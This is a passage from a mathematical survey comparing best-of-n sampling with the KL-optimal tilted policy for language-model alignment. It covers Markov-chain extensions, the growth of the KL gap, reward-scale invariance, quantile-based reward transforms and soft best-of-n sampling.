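Yang and colleagues check the result at $m=10$, where $n=e^{1.1}\approx3$. They describe the average token frequencies of best-of-3, which they plot, as remarkably close to the tilted policy's, but the match is weaker than that suggests. By a normal approximation with a correction for skewness, best-of-3 uses A, B and C with frequencies of about 0.30, 0.49 and 0.21, compared with 0.39, 0.45 and 0.16 for the tilted policy. It achieves a little over half of the tilted policy's gain in reward, and the KL gap is about 0.28 nats. Much of the difference arises because best-of-3 leaves part of the KL budget unused. Best-of-7, which has almost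 the same divergence as the tilted policy, achieves about 90% of the gain.

### Tokens that depend on the previous token

In 2026 Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov chains, in which the distribution of the next token depends only on the current one. Let $P_{ab}$ be the base policy's probability of writing $b$ after $a$. Each adjacent pair has a reward $r_{ab}$, and the reward of a response is the sum over its $m$ pairs. A penalty for immediately repeating a token has this form.

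The tilted policy now depends on the tilted matrix

$$G_{ab}=P_{ab}\,e^{r_{ab}/\beta}.$$

Multiplying $G$ by itself $m$ times adds up the weights of all possible responses, which gives the normalising constant $Z$. If every token can eventually follow every other and the chain has no fixed cycle, $Z$ grows like $\lambda^m$, where $\lambda$ is now the largest eigenvalue of $G$, so $(\log Z)/m$ tends to $\log\lambda$. If the tokens are independent and each has its own reward, $\lambda$ equals the constant $z$ above.

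Except near the end of a response, the tilted policy is close to a Markov chain too. Its probability of writing $b$ after $a$ is

$$\frac{G_{ab}\,h_b}{\lambda\,h_a},$$

where $h$ is the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda$. The factor $h_b$ is large if $b$ tends to lead to high rewards later on.

The proof counts adjacent pairs instead of single tokens. As before, the best of $e^{m\delta}$ draws has the highest average reward per token, $s$, that is possible within $\delta$ nats per token. Putting this into the formula for the gap and dividing by $m$ gives the limit

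$$\delta-\frac s\beta+\log\lambda.$$

This is zero, which follows from the log ratio of the tilted chain to the base chain for one step, $r_{ab}/\beta+\log h_b-\log h_a-\log\lambda$. Over a long response the chain arrives at each token as often as it leaves it, so the two $h$ terms cancel on average. This leaves $s/\beta-\log\lambda$, the tilted chain's divergence per token, which equals $\delta$ by the choice of $\beta$.

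In a two-token example, the base policy repeats the last token with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2, and each switch earns a reward of 1. At $\beta=0.72$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 4, so every entry of $G$ is 0.8 and its largest eigenvalue is 1.6. The tilted chain switches half the time, so $s=0.5$ and $\delta=0.223$. The limit is then $0.223-0.693+0.470=0$.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar point out that a language model with a limited context is also a Markov chain, with each possible context as a state. Formally this covers real models, but it has little practical use. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even a context of 100 tokens has about $10^{470}$ states. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the limit probably matters only for responses much longer than the number of tokens after which an earlier context has little effect on the output. A reward model that scores the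 response as a whole fits the assumptions only if the context covers the whole response, in which case the response is not long compared with the context.

### What dividing by m hides

Even a growing gap goes to zero when divided by $m$, as long as it grows more slowly than $m$. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the claim in Yang and colleagues' introduction that the gap itself is vanishingly small. The following calculation, which isn't from any of the papers discussed here, shows that the gap grows without limit, like half the logarithm of $m$.

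Take independent tokens again. Let $s$ be the tilted policy's average reward per token and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one token's reward under it. The tilted policy's total reward is then approximately normal, with mean $ms$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt m$. To find how the base policy's total reward behaves near $ms$, undo the tilt. The base probability of a response is its tilted probability times $Z\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and at a total reward of $ms+t$ this factor equals $e^{-m\delta}e^{-t/\beta}$. For $t$ much smaller than $\sqrt m$, the tilted density is nearly constant at $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi m})$. Integrating over all $t$ above some $x$ gives

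$$P_{\pi_0}(r\ge ms+x)\approx e^{-m\delta}\,\frac{\beta\,e^{-x/\beta}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi m}}.$$

With $n=e^{m\delta}$ draws, the factor $e^{-m\delta}$ cancels, and the expected number of draws above $ms+x$ is $\beta e^{-x/\beta}/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi m})$. The highest reward therefore follows a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the maximum of many draws with an exponential tail. Its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r]\approx ms-\beta\log\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi m}}{\beta}+0.577\,\beta,$$

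and its standard deviation is $1.28\beta$, which does not depend on $m$. So the total reward of best-of-n varies by a constant amount, while that of the tilted policy varies by about $\sqrt m$.

Now use the gap identity. Best-of-n has a divergence of about $m\delta-1$ from the base policy and the tilted policy has $m\delta$, so these terms contribute $-1$. Adding the difference in reward divided by $\beta$ gives

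$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\approx\tfrac12\log m+\log\frac\sigma\beta-0.66.$$

The calculation assumes the token rewards are non-lattice, meaning the differences between them are not all multiples of one number. Otherwise the total reward can only take evenly spaced values, which changes the constant but not the growth. The table applies the formula to the three-token example, where $\sigma=0.67$.

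| $m$ | Draws $n$ | KL gap | Gap per token | Std. dev. of total reward, tilted | Std. dev. of total reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6\times10^4$ | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | $6\times10^{47}$ | 2.05 | 0.0021 | 21 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | $5\times10^{477}$ | 3.20 | 0.0003 | 67 | 1.8 |

A different matching rule doesn't reduce the gap. Multiplying $n$ by a constant $c$ raises the divergence of best-of-n by $\log c$ and its expected reward by $\beta\log c$, which cancel in the gap identity. The gap comes from the difference in spread, which no choice of $n$ removes. Since $\log n$ is proportional to $m$ here, the result also agrees with the earlier one for normally distributed rewards, where the gap grows like $\tfrac12\log\log n$.

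The growing gap is harmless if only average reward matters. At $m=1{,}000$, the expected total reward of best-of-n is about 4 points below the tilted policy's 1,007. But best-of-n samples are a poor substitute when samples from the tilted policy are needed. For example, they would give a badly wrong estimate of how much the tilted policy's quality varies. For very long responses, the total reward alone is nearly always enough to tell which of the two policies produced a response.

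### The 2024 conjecture about rare outcomes

Yang and colleagues show that under the tilted policy, the probability of an average reward near $t$, for $t$ other than $s$, falls like $e^{-mJ(t)}$, and they derive the rate function $J$. They conjecture that best-of-n has the same rate function, so that the probabilities of rare outcomes would also fall at the same exponential rate under both policies.

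Their own proof contradicts this for low rewards. Let $J_0(t)$ be the corresponding rate for the base policy, which equals $\delta$ at $t=s$. For $t$ between the base policy's average reward and $s$, best-of-n returns an average below $t$ only if all $n$ draws are below it. The expected number of draws above $t$ is about $e^{m(\delta-J_0(t))}$, which is exponentially large, so the probability of having none is about

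$$\exp\!\big(-e^{m(\delta-J_0(t))}\big).$$

This is doubly exponentially small. The tilted policy's probability of the same outcome is only exponentially small, so the two rates can't be equal.

The rates differ for high rewards too. For $t$ above $s$, best-of-n can succeed only if one of its $e^{m\delta}$ draws does, so its rate is $J_0(t)-\delta$. Undoing the tilt as before gives the tilted policy's rate:

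$$J(t)=J_0(t)-\delta-\frac{t-s}{\beta}.$$

This is lower by $(t-s)/\beta$, so unusually good responses are also exponentially more common under the tilted policy than under best-of-n. In the three-token example with $m=100$ and $n\approx60{,}000$, the tilted policy averages 0.90 or less per token about 5% of the time, while best-of-n does so with probability below $10^{-20}$. The tilted policy averages 1.10 or more about 8% of the time, while best-of-n does so about 0.004% of the time.

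The conjecture is therefore false as stated. Balasundaram and Rameshwar do not address it, although their proof contains a doubly exponential bound of the same kind for Markov chains. The difference on the low side may be good for safety, but it means users can't estimate the tilted policy's failure rate by running best-of-n.

### Why short stretches of text still agree

The two policies do become alike on a few tokens, though not on the whole response, as responses get longer. A closely related result in probability theory is the Gibbs conditioning principle. If we keep only those sequences of independent draws whose average is unusually high, the first few draws of a long sequence behave like independent draws from the tilted distribution. The name comes from statistical physics, where a few particles in a large system with a fixed total energy follow an exponentially tilted distribution.

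Csiszár proved a general version, with convergence in KL divergence, in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). Dembo and Zeitouni later named the principle, according to *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2025). Csiszár and colleagues extended it to conditions on adjacent pairs. Their limit is a Markov chain built from the same tilted matrix and eigenvalue as in the 2026 theorem.

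The rewind-and-repeat procedure, which samples until a response reaches a reward threshold, does this conditioning exactly. Best-of-n does nearly the same thing, with a threshold set by the other draws. In both cases, the agreement arises because all orderings are equally likely given the winner's token frequencies, so reading its first few tokens is like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the urn is large, this is almost the same as drawing them independently, and the urn's proportions are close to $\varphi$.

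The theorem of Yang and colleagues is strong enough to prove this. Divide a response into $m/\ell$ stretches of $\ell$ tokens. Because the tilted policy's stretches are independent, the KL gap for the whole response is at least the sum of the gaps for the stretches. All stretches have the same gap, since order doesn't matter, and therefore

$$\text{gap for }\ell\text{ tokens}\;\le\;\frac{\ell}{m}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

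If the gap per token goes to zero, so does the gap for any fixed number of tokens. In the three-token example with $m=1{,}000$, a stretch of ten tokens has a gap of at most 0.02 nats, compared with 2.05 for the whole response. The gap for a stretch still goes to zero if its length $\ell$ grows with the response, as long as $\ell\log m$ grows more slowly than $m$. Cattiaux and Gozlan (2002) note that such refinements are also known for the conditioning principle. Dembo and Zeitouni (1996) treat them in *Refinements of the Gibbs conditioning principle*.

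The difference between the policies is thus spread over the whole response. Best-of-n keeps the total reward nearly constant, which gives each pair of token rewards a negative correlation of about $-1/m$. With $m=1{,}000$, this is too small to notice in a few tokens, but there are almost 500,000 pairs, and their correlations together cancel nearly all of the variation in the total.

The equivalence depends on the reward coming from many tokens. Cator and Ferrari give an example with normal variables whose variances differ. If the variances sum to infinity, conditioning on the sum of the variables leaves the variance of the first few unchanged in the limit, as tilting does. If the variances have a finite sum, conditioning changes the variance of each variable and the equivalence fails. In a mathematical answer whose reward depends mainly on the final number, extra tokens of explanation add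 almost no variance to the reward, so a longer answer would not bring the two policies closer on the tokens that give that number.

### The number of draws that long responses need

The theorem keeps $\delta$ fixed, so $n$ grows exponentially with length. At $\delta=0.1$ nats per token, a 100-token response needs $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ draws, a 200-token response needs nearly 500 million, and a 1,000-token response needs about $3\times10^{43}$.

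In practice users fix $n$ instead. With $n=64$ and 500 tokens, $\log n$ is only 0.008 nats per token, so best-of-n barely changes the probability of any given token. The theorem doesn't cover this case. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent token rewards is approximately normal, so at equal KL divergence the gap approaches its value for normal rewards, 0.29 nats for $n=16$ and 0.44 for $n=64$. Making the responses longer doesn't shrink the gap further. The gap divided by $m$ still goes to zero, as it would for any bounded gap.

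*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* quantifies the cost in terms of reward. It assumes independent tokens with rewards between 0 and 1 and measures the average reward per token. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded quantities, the probability that one response beats the base policy's average by $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. It follows that best-of-n can raise the average reward by at most

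$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{2m}}.$$

For $n=64$ this limit is 0.14 at 100 tokens and 0.05 at 1,000 tokens. A gain of 0.1 requires at least 8 draws at 100 tokens and nearly 500 million at 1,000. Longer responses are harder to improve because their averages vary less from draw to draw.

### Selecting token by token

The same paper compares this with a procedure that draws $n$ candidates for each token and keeps the best one before moving to the next. Suppose each token either passes or fails, and the base policy's tokens pass half the time. Four candidates per token raise the pass rate to 94%, whatever the length of the response. For best-of-n on whole responses, even a 90% pass rate requires a divergence of 0.37 nats per token. For a 100-token response, that requires sampling about $10^{16}$ complete responses, while the token-by-token procedure samples only 400 candidate tokens.

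However, the equivalence theorem doesn't apply to selection by token. Each token has its own gap, and the gaps of independent tokens add up. Pass/fail rewards are an exception, because best-of-n then matches a tilted policy exactly. In the three-token example, best-of-2 applied to each token is 0.156 nats per token from the base policy. Its gap to the tilted policy at that distance is 0.034 nats per token, or 3.4 nats over 100 tokens. Selecting whole responses with the same total divergence has a gap of about 1.1 nats, but it needs around 16 million draws, which is far more computation than selecting by token.

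If rewards add up over independent tokens and the token probabilities are available, neither procedure is necessary, because the tilted policy is a product of the distributions $\varphi$, and computing $\varphi$ requires only a sum over the vocabulary. With real text, however, a reward model usually scores only complete responses, so selecting token by token requires running another model at every step to score unfinished ones. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points to process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, as a way to select in units larger than a token but smaller than a response.

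The paper also states that a language model's tokens are not independent and that its rewards are almost certainly not additive. Yang and colleagues call their own assumptions strong, though they expect the results to extend beyond them. The Markov theorem relaxes independence but still assumes a local version of additivity. Neither theorem bounds the gap for a real model with a few dozen draws, so the estimate from a pool of scored responses is a better guide.

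## Deciding whether the scale of the reward should count

A reward model learns mostly from judgements about which of two responses is better, so the scale of its rewards, meaning the sizes of the differences between them, is partly arbitrary. The tilted policy depends on this scale, while best-of-n sampling depends only on how the rewards rank the responses. The comparisons so far have treated the scale as meaningful. If it carries no information, a large KL gap is no reason to prefer the tilted policy.

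### Why best-of-n ignores the scale

If best-of-n breaks ties in the same way, replacing every reward $r(y)$ with $h(r(y))$, where $h$ is a strictly increasing function, doesn't change its distribution. The $n$ draws keep the same order and the same ties, so best-of-n returns the same response from the same draws. The formula for $\pi_n$ gives the same result because it depends only on the base policy, $F$ and $F^-$, and neither $F$ nor $F^-$ changes, since $h(r(z))\le h(r(y))$ exactly when $r(z)\le r(y)$. Best-of-n never compares responses to different prompts, so $h$ can differ between prompts.

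The tilted policy tolerates much less. It multiplies the base policy's odds between two responses by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the KL-optimal policy unchanged, and multiplying every reward by $a>0$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. Any other transformation changes the ratios between reward differences, which no choice of $\beta$ can undo.

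The table shows the tilted policy for the earlier example of five equally likely responses with $\beta=0.5$, using the original rewards, the doubled rewards, the logarithms of the original rewards, and the original rewards clipped at a maximum of 2.

| Reward | Tilted, original | Tilted, doubled | Tilted, logarithm | Tilted, clipped | Best-of-4 | Best-of-4, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
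| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1.4 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 1.7 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.160 | 0.184 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 2.1 | 0.171 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.335 | 0.280 | 0.435 |
| 2.8 | 0.692 | 0.928 | 0.433 | 0.335 | 0.590 | 0.435 |
| KL from base | 0.648 | 1.302 | 0.209 | 0.194 | 0.607 | 0.550 |

Doubling the rewards raises the top response's probability under the KL-optimal policy from 69% to 93%, and doubling $\beta$ to 1 would undo the change. Taking the logarithm of the original rewards instead lowers it from 69% to 43%. No $\beta$ restores the original policy in this case, because the logarithm changes the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. The gap between the two best responses was larger than the gap between the two worst (0.7 against 0.4), but after the logarithm it is smaller (0.29 against 0.34). The best-of-4 policy is the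 same in all three cases.

### Where the invariance stops

Clipping changes best-of-4 because it isn't strictly increasing. The two best responses now tie at 2, so best-of-4 chooses between them at random, and its average original reward falls from 2.45 to 2.34. Rounding the scores can also create ties, even when the function applied to them is strictly increasing mathematically. In single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ rounds to exactly 1 for scores above about 17.

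The invariance also fails if we transform several rewards before adding them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two rewards, which could be for helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats a reference response 90% of the time on both properties. A second response beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. On the log-odds scale of the reward model, the raw rewards of both responses sum to 4.39. If we first convert each reward to the log of its winning probability, the sums become $\log 0.81$ and $\log 0.45$, so the first response scores higher. If we raise the second response's 45% to 50%, it has the higher raw sum but still the lower transformed sum.

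This affects best-of-n in practice. Wang and colleagues ran it with up to 191 draws and counted a response as a success if it scored above the base model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing by the sum of transformed rewards succeeded more often than choosing by a weighted sum of raw rewards.

Scale matters again when a system compares rewards across prompts or with a cost. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for selection across prompts. Subtracting a different constant for each prompt preserves the order within each prompt, but it can change which responses such a selection keeps. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, study a system that draws one batch of responses and then decides whether a second is worth the computation and the wait. A user can't sensibly subtract seconds from a reward with arbitrary units, so they replace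 each reward with its quantile. If the best response so far is at quantile $u$, then $N$ more draws raise the expected quantile by

$$\int_u^1(1-t^N)\,dt=(1-u)-\frac{1-u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

At the 90th percentile, four more draws add only 0.018. The same trade-off between quality and cost then works for any reward model.

### What preference data reveal about scale

If labelers always pick the better of two responses, their choices reveal only the ranking. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same labels as rewards of 1, 2 and 300. Expected reward is then a poor way to compare policies, because the result can depend on which set of rewards is used. Suppose one policy always returns the middle response, while another returns the best or the worst with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 2 under the first set, but under the second set the expected rewards are 2 and 150.5. For this reason,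 Gui and colleagues judge policies by win rate against the base policy instead of expected reward.

Labelers' mistakes can reveal how much higher one response's reward is than another's, which consistently correct choices would not. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which labelers prefer a response whose reward is $d$ higher with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Knowing how often each response wins is therefore enough to recover the differences between rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on having unlimited data.

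Both conditions are doubtful for reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows if the differences between labelers' biases have a logistic distribution. A normal distribution is also plausible, but it gives a different scale. Suppose one response beats a rival 90% of the time and another beats the same rival 99.9% of the time. Their advantages are 2.2 and 6.9 points under the logistic formula, a ratio of 3.1, and 1.3 and 3.1 points under the normal one, a ratio of 2.4. Because the ratios differ, changing $\beta$ can't make the two scales agree.

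The data are also sparse. Each response usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate winning probabilities by generalising from similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and a correct Bradley–Terry model, a neural network can still recover the reward up to an additive constant. But their error bound for reward differences grows as the winning probability approaches 0 or 1. Estimating a probability as 50.5% instead of 50% changes the reward difference by 0.02 points, but estimating 99.5% instead of 99% changes it by 0.7 points. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.7 points multiplies the tilted policy's odds between the two responses by about a thousand. Preference data are therefore least reliable about large reward differences, which affect the tilted policy most.

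Even a correct Bradley–Terry scale measures how consistently people prefer one response to another, when we may want to know how much the difference matters to them. A small formatting error that nearly everyone notices can produce a larger reward difference than a serious factual error that most labelers miss. The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. If people agree 95% of the time on one prompt and 73% on another, the typical reward difference is about three times as large on the first, whether or not more is at stake there.

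For these reasons, some researchers prefer to measure success by win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a true numerical reward exists if people only supply comparisons. The win rate of best-of-n is close to the highest possible for its KL divergence from the base policy. The exact optimum is the base policy tilted by $F$, because the win rate against the base policy is the average of $F$.

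### When the size of a difference matters

The drawback of a ranking is that it doesn't show when one response is far better than the rest. If the top reward in the five-response example were 28 instead of 2.8, best-of-4 would still return that response 59% of the time, while the tilted policy would almost always return it. If the 28 reflects real quality, best-of-4 misses a much better response the other 41% of the time, because that response isn't among its four samples.

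Some rewards have a meaningful scale without labelers, such as the share of tests that a program passes, its running time or the money it saves. Suppose candidate programs pass between 90% and 92% of the tests on one task, and between 10% and 90% on another. Most users would rather improve results on the second task, but quantiles treat the two alike. Jacobson and colleagues make a similar exception for rewards that measure correctness, noting that quantiles then optimise relative performance on each prompt, while the original rewards optimise average accuracy.

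People can also supply the missing information if asked. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collected cardinal feedback, which records how much better one response is than another, and found that people preferred the models trained on it. Choices between gambles would also work, because whether someone prefers a guaranteed middling response to an even chance of the best or the worst depends on how far apart the three are in value to them. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough such choices determine the total reward of each sequence of actions up to an added constant and a change of units. The same two changes leave the tilted policy unaffected, if we adjust $\beta$ for the units.

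Sun and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a reward model needs to be correct only up to an increasing transformation. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n but not for KL-regularised RL. *RRC* (2026) argues that the gaps between rewards set the relative sizes of policy updates during training, so if the ranking is right but the gaps are wrong, the updates have the wrong relative sizes. But its proof assumes that responses have a true numerical quality, which defenders of win rate doubt.

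### How the two methods divide KL among prompts

The scale of the reward also matters when many prompts share one value of $n$ or $\beta$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is nearly the same on every prompt with long answers, whereas that of the tilted policy is larger on prompts where rewards vary more.

When rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilted policy has a KL divergence of $K=\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ and raises the mean reward by $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The marginal gain is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{2K}=\beta$ per nat. Using the same $\beta$ for every prompt makes this marginal gain equal across prompts, which is the condition for the highest average reward at a given average KL.

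Now suppose the standard deviation is 1 for half of the prompts and 3 for the other half. The table compares four policies, each with an average KL of about 1.84 nats.

| Policy | KL, $\sigma=1$ | KL, $\sigma=3$ | Gain, $\sigma=1$ | Gain, $\sigma=3$ | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, one $\beta$ (1.17) | 0.37 | 3.30 | 0.86 | 7.71 | 4.28 |
| Tilted, equal KL | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 5.75 | 3.83 |
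| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 5.30 | 3.53 |
| Best-of-3 and best-of-68 | 0.43 | 3.23 | 0.85 | 7.10 | 3.97 |

With one $\beta$, the tilted policy uses 90% of its KL on the prompts with more varied rewards. Dividing the KL equally lowers the average gain by 10.6%. Best-of-16 loses a further 8% because, even on a single prompt, it isn't the tilted policy for normally distributed rewards. Its average gain is therefore 18% below the optimum.

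A user can recover much of this by varying $n$. Drawing 3 responses for the first kind of prompt and 68 for the second gains 12% more than best-of-16 at the same average KL, but requires more than twice as many draws. If the constraint is the number of draws rather than the KL, dividing 32 draws into 9 and 23 instead of 16 and 16 raises the average reward by only 3%.

All of this assumes that a point of reward is worth the same on both kinds of prompts. Suppose instead that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and the reward model exaggerates differences threefold on the second kind. The tilted policy with one $\beta$ still uses 90% of its KL on the second kind, and its average gain in true quality is 1.71, compared with 1.92 for equal KL, which is again a loss of 10.6%. In this example, the loss is the same whether we trust a meaningless scale or ignore a meaningful one,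 so the decision depends only on which mistake is more likely.

### Training on a transformed reward

Someone who wants to train a model but distrusts the scale can transform the reward first. The tilted policy for the new reward then becomes the target. Wang and colleagues use

$$u(y)=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $u$ is the log probability that $y$ beats the reference. It rises almost in line with $r$ for responses well below the reference and flattens out above it. At $\beta=1$, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies the odds of a response by about 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under $u$.

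The reference must depend on the prompt, because a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of the base model's rewards, and for harmlessness they used the reward of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". In their RL experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence, and the trained models relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the same constant doesn't change the tilted policy. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero worsened the results.

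This transformation can turn the tilted policy into best-of-n. If base-policy rewards have a logistic distribution with scale 1 and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is their median, then $F(y)=1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r_{\text{ref}})})$, so $u$ is exactly the log quantile. Training with $\beta=1/(n-1)$ then targets best-of-n. Real rewards will fit this distribution only roughly, and unlike the log quantile, $u$ changes if we rescale the original reward.

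Replacing a reward with its quantile under the base policy removes its scale. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with a calibrated reward, defined as the probability that a response beats a random base-policy response, counting a tie as half a win. Strictly increasing transformations of the original reward leave the calibrated reward unchanged, and without ties it is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy on every prompt. *InfAlign* trains a model to do well when a user later applies best-of-n to it, or when an attacker keeps the worst of $n$ responses. For each case, it applies a further function to the calibrated reward before running ordinary KL-regularised RL, and exponential functions came close to optimal. Win rates after selection improved by 8–12% for best-of-n and 4–9% for worst-of-n.

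A uniform reward also solves the problem of the normalising constant. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use $F$ as the reward, which gives

$$Z=\int_0^1e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

for every prompt, if ties are negligible. They can then train the model by regression, moving $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ towards its known target $F(y)-\beta\log Z$ one response at a time. With the original reward, estimating $Z$ can be hopeless. For standard normal rewards and $\beta=0.1$, they calculate that it would take about $10^{40}$ samples. QRPO still has to estimate $F$, but its experiments used only 1 to 20 base-policy responses per prompt.

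The same $\beta$ then has the same meaning for every reward model, and the target is close to best-of-n. Matrenok and colleagues suggest matching them with $n=1/\beta+1$, which gives best-of-11 at $\beta=0.1$. By the gap identity, the KL gap is then 0.02 nats, while best-of-9 is slightly closer at 0.006 nats.

On a LeetCode programming task, the QRPO model passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the model before training. This doesn't show that ranks are better than raw rewards, because the methods differ in other ways. QRPO also discards the scale of the reward, which is meaningful here because the reward is the pass rate.

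*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) ranks the responses within each group generated during training and converts each rank to the corresponding quantile of a normal distribution. The best of eight responses gets a score of 1.53 however far its reward is above the others, so one extreme reward can't dominate an update. A fixed reward of this kind, based on base-policy quantiles, would give the tilted policy the same KL divergence from the base policy on every prompt, as best-of-n does. But it would not remove the gap of 0.29 nats that we found for best-of-16 with normal rewards.

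*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) also starts from ranks, then gives extra reward to the winner, because evenly spaced ranks would make every step equally important. Discarding the original scale therefore leaves the designer of the training method to decide how much better the best response is, by choosing the curve that turns ranks into rewards.

A designer can also choose how strongly to optimise each prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study models trained to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts, with a KL penalty. For pass/fail rewards, they prove that the optimal policy is the ordinary tilted policy with a different penalty on each prompt,

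$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on one attempt. Multiplying the reward by $\beta/\beta_{\text{eff}}$ and keeping $\beta$ fixed has the same effect. With $k=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, the effective penalty is 0.81 on a prompt where the base policy succeeds 20% of the time and about 18 where it succeeds 80% of the time. Best-of-4 goes the other way, with matching penalties of 0.57 and 0.20. Best-of-n is therefore a poor substitute for a model trained on this objective, because it optimises hardest on the prompts that such a model leaves almost unchanged.

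## Softening the selection to come closer to the optimal policy

If the sizes of the reward differences do matter, the selection rule has to use them. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ responses, as best-of-n does, but picks one at random, giving higher-reward responses a higher probability. As $n$ grows, it approaches the tilted policy whatever the prompt's reward distribution, provided the tilted policy exists, but it can need many draws to get close.

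### The algorithm and its limits

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* defines the procedure in three steps. Draw $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the base policy, compute their rewards, and return $y_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

With a single draw there is nothing to choose, and with a very large $\beta$ all draws have almost the same weight, so in both cases the output follows the base policy. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the top-scoring draw takes all the weight, and the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n with random tie-breaking. If $\beta$ stays fixed and $n$ grows, the pool comes to contain responses in their base-policy proportions. Weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives the tilted policy for that $\beta$. (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Phan and colleagues and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* put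 the parameter in the numerator, so theirs is $1/\beta$.)

The table compares the two methods on the earlier prompt with a poor, a fair and a good response. The target is the tilted policy with $\beta\approx0.34$, which is 0.425 nats from the base policy.

| $n$ | KL gap, best-of-n | KL gap, soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.014 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.001 |

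On this prompt, best-of-n comes closest to the optimal policy at $n=2$, with a gap of 0.18 nats, and overshoots at larger $n$. Soft best-of-n keeps getting closer as $n$ grows.

Soft best-of-n is equivalent to ordinary best-of-n with random noise added to the rewards. This equivalence is known as the Gumbel-max trick, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* offers it as a motivation for the method. The procedure adds independent noise to each reward, drawn from a Gumbel distribution and multiplied by $\beta$, and returns the response with the highest noisy reward. The noise has a standard deviation of $1.28\beta$, so reward differences much smaller than $\beta$ hardly affect the choice.

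### An older method from statistics

Statisticians call this procedure sampling-importance resampling. *Improved Sampling‐Importance Resampling and Reduced Bias Importance Sampling* (Skare, Bølviken and Holden, 2003) describes it as a way to sample from a target distribution that is hard to sample from directly. The procedure draws a sample from an easier proposal distribution, then draws a smaller sample from the first one, with probabilities proportional to the ratio of target to proposal.

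Here the target is the tilted policy, the proposal is the base policy, and the smaller sample has size one. The ratio is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The unknown $Z$ is the same for every draw, so it cancels when we normalise the probabilities. Phan and colleagues point out this correspondence explicitly. Because of it, decades of results on importance sampling apply to soft best-of-n, including some that correct the newer theory.

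### The output distribution and an upper bound

Write $w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for the weight of a response. The first draw is $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the procedure then selects it with a probability that depends on the other $n-1$ draws. Every draw has the same chance of being $y$ and being selected, and the procedure selects only one, so

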